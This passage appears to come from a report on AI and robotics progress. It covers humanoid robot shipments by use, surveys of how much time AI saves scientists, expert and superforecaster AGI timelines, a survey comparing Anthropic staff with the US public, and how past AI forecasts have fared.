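| Serving and guiding customers | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

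Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. If production of robotic arms continued at last year's rate, manufacturers made around 70 arms for each of those humanoids.

IDC's figures are similar. According to Koetsier, about 69% of humanoids went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% the year before. TechNode, however, reports that over 70% were in industrial or commercial use. The difference may partly come from how uses are classified, since hiring out a robot to dance at a shop opening is a commercial use.

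Service uses of humanoid robots have grown most in recent months. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a summary of Counterpoint's latest report, attributes third-quarter growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public transport. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Robots from Galbot, also Chinese, have moved from trials to regular operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. The pharmacy robots do useful work, finding a box among thousands of different ones and handing it over. But theme park visitors may come to see the robot itself, so a slow or clumsy one can still earn money there.

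Humanoids in factories and warehouses are still mostly in trials, according to Counterpoint's associate director, Ethan Qi. But AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. American companies were further behind in 2025. IT Brief Australia reports that Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Apptronik each shipped only tens of robots that year, mostly for trials, while Tesla was still testing its humanoid internally.

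Robots that people steer to produce training data could matter more than their current output suggests. They accounted for 22% of humanoid revenue in 2025, compared with 17% for manufacturing, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. If the data makes robots good enough for ordinary jobs, these sales will have helped create later demand. If it doesn't, the customers may stop buying once they have enough robots to collect data.

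Shipment figures don't show which of these is happening, because they don't include how many hours each robot works, how fast it is compared with a person, or how often someone has to step in. Repeat purchases by factories would be better evidence. Counterpoint once forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would receive 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics received 18%. The firm now expects factory and warehouse use to expand more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

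## Surveys of scientists and forecasts

Researchers can use surveys to ask engineers directly whether they now develop products faster, which sales figures for robots don't show. Some surveys cover how AI affects people's work now, and others cover how they expect it to affect their work later. People can be wrong about both, but they have some experience of its current effects.

### What scientists report now

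*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. A scientist who works 45 hours a week would therefore do about 52 hours' worth of work. That is a speed-up of about 1.16 times, compared with the tenfold speed-up needed for the forecast of a century of progress in a decade.

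The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, and developers in METR's study believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. It isn't obvious what counts as a saving, either. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts timing a single task with comparing two whole workflows, each followed until somebody uses the result. Some of the time AI appears to save on a task is spent later on finding and fixing mistakes.

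In Lijo's model, this can happen to people who trust AI too much. Suppose it takes ten minutes on average to find an error, and a worker thinks errors are a third as common as they are. The worker spends 11 minutes less on checking than would be best. The errors missed as a result take up 20 minutes later, so the worker looks faster but loses 9 minutes overall. In a laboratory, a missed error could cause an experiment to fail.

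Records of how scientists use AI also point to a modest overall gain. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Doing these tasks faster helps, but it doesn't shorten experiments. Scientists also followed up on about a third of their requests, asking the AI to explain, check or revise its answer.

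### Why untested ideas pile up

About 41% of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

Suppose a robotics laboratory thinks of ten promising gripper designs a month and tests all ten. If AI raises that to 15 designs but the laboratory can still test only ten, it will have 60 untested designs after a year. Testing is then the slow step, and more ideas won't help. Codreanu and colleagues interpret their results this way, and Codreanu says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do very well.

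But research can speed up even as the backlog grows. If AI also helped the laboratory test 12 designs a month instead of 10, the laboratory would learn 20% faster and still have 36 untested designs after a year.

The backlog of untested ideas could also have grown for other reasons. AI may produce many plausible ideas that aren't worth testing, in which case leaving them untested does no harm. A laboratory that loses funding or staff builds up a backlog even if nobody there uses AI. Scientists may also not have time to decide which ideas to test.

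A little evidence supports the last explanation. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that used AI assistants for a short research project. The teams logged 33 exchanges with AI. They accepted the result of one and recorded no decision about 27. All three complained that they had too much material to take in. The study was tiny, and the participants were in a hurry. Which explanation is right matters because a laboratory that can't read all its ideas could use AI to rank them, whereas one that can't test them needs more equipment.

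### What scientists expect

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 respondents to OpenAI's survey imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% of them expected it to come sooner with AI.

The 97.6% figure supports the forecast much less than it seems to. It counts a scientist who expects the discovery in nine years, a speed-up of 1.1, the same as one who expects it in one year, a speed-up of ten. The study also covered scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, who probably find AI more useful than their colleagues do.

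### When AI might do all office work

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel about AI. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

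FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that anyone can buy and that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

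In the survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that this would happen, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes the event will happen this century. If there is a 20% chance that it won't, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate questions don't combine exactly. The experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between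 experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The milestone is a poor guide to when research might speed up. A single occupation in which AI falls short would delay the milestone, even if agents had been doing nearly all scientific thinking for years. The definition also leaves out physical work, so AI could meet it and still be unable to install a robot arm.

Forecasts for narrower milestones can therefore be much earlier without contradicting the panel. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The predicted dates are far earlier than 2050, but they concern one occupation at one company.

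The panel now rates AI as more important than it did before. FRI asked how AI would rank among past technologies by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, the "technology of the century". They gave another 35% chance that it would be more important than that, including a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture. A century of progress in a decade would presumably fall among these more important outcomes, so the experts don't dismiss the possibility.

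### Anthropic's staff and the public

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions in August. One question asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled expert. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about the future.

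| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI makes a work task at least four times as fast | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Average share of their own job they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

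According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 staff took part. When the polling company repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39%.

The researchers calculated the 17% growth rate by feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model; nobody in the survey predicted that figure. Even the public's answers imply growth more than twice the historical 2%. Charles Jones co-wrote the study, but the slower path in his work with Tonetti reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Much therefore depends on how a model converts beliefs about tasks into growth.

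Beliefs about time savings explain more of the difference in implied growth than the answers to any other question. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much time AI saves them, as METR's developers did, the 17.1% figure is too high even if the staff are right about what AI will be able to do.

#### Why the answers differ

Anthropic's staff use the best models all day, while most people, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. Someone who has watched an agent go from fixing single bugs to running whole experiments in a year will naturally expect more from the next four years. However, agents work best in software, and someone who sees them mainly there may expect too much of them in other fields.

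The staff also have a financial interest in the answer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress. But they may have expected rapid progress before they joined. Nolan writes that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, so it is likely to have attracted people who already thought AI would become very powerful.

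Wording probably explains part of the gap too. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The researchers left the "don't know" answers out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

"Nobel-level discovery" is also vague. AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so one person might think AI has nearly reached the milestone, while another might expect AI to come up with a theory and test it without human help. The question is only whether AI will be able to make such a discovery at all, and one in 2030 wouldn't mean that science had sped up, since people make several a year.

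FRI has also had trouble with wording. Some of its questions ask what the panel will later agree on, because nobody else can settle them, so each person is partly predicting other people's opinions. FRI had to revise its first report after readers pointed out that it had misinterpreted answers to one such question, according to the discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasts about robots

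Forecasts about robots put more weight on production and cost. In *Laborers and Movers*, the forecasting site Metaculus asks how US employment in these jobs will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. In the comments, one professional forecaster calls humanoid robots experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use too much energy, but sees almost no limit to automation once the technology matures. Another expects effects soon because robot companies are aiming at these jobs.

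A third forecaster points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. Building 7 million humanoids would take 140 years at this year's expected output of about 50,000, but about a year at the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. Forecasts for 2035 therefore depend heavily on whether and when that surge comes. Employment is also an imperfect measure, since cheaper moving could lead people to move more often.

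Self-driving cars are a more advanced case because they already carry paying passengers. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the experts' median forecast in the FRI panel's first report was that self-driving cars will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public's was 12%.

Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoids will soon learn dexterity, thinks people underestimate the work that follows a successful demonstration. He argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers. He describes a Waymo self-driving car that left him at the wrong place despite over 20 minutes on a call with customer support. A growing fleet also needs larger supply chains and more support staff, which better driving software doesn't provide. Unlike most forecasters, Brooks publishes dated predictions about robots and scores them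 every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on difficult tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to FRI (2025), the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

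The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In its first report, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, as Wladawsky-Berger reports. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the report came out.

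This spring the panel predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

These examples are memorable partly because they were surprises, but a broader comparison gives the same result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

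That record should somewhat raise confidence in short timelines. But anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid, and 18 months is too short to tell good judgement from constant optimism.

Bold predictions about AI's effects on the world have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. One of the four misses was that hospitals could stop training radiologists because AI would replace them. Another was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The date was wrong, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence, but three of the four misses were about AI taking over real work rather than passing a test.

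Predictions about adoption can improve with practice. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the AI use that US businesses predicted in Census Bureau surveys with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Businesses first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. They were predicting their own use of software they could try cheaply, whereas a factory owner who has never used a humanoid robot has much less experience on which to base a prediction.
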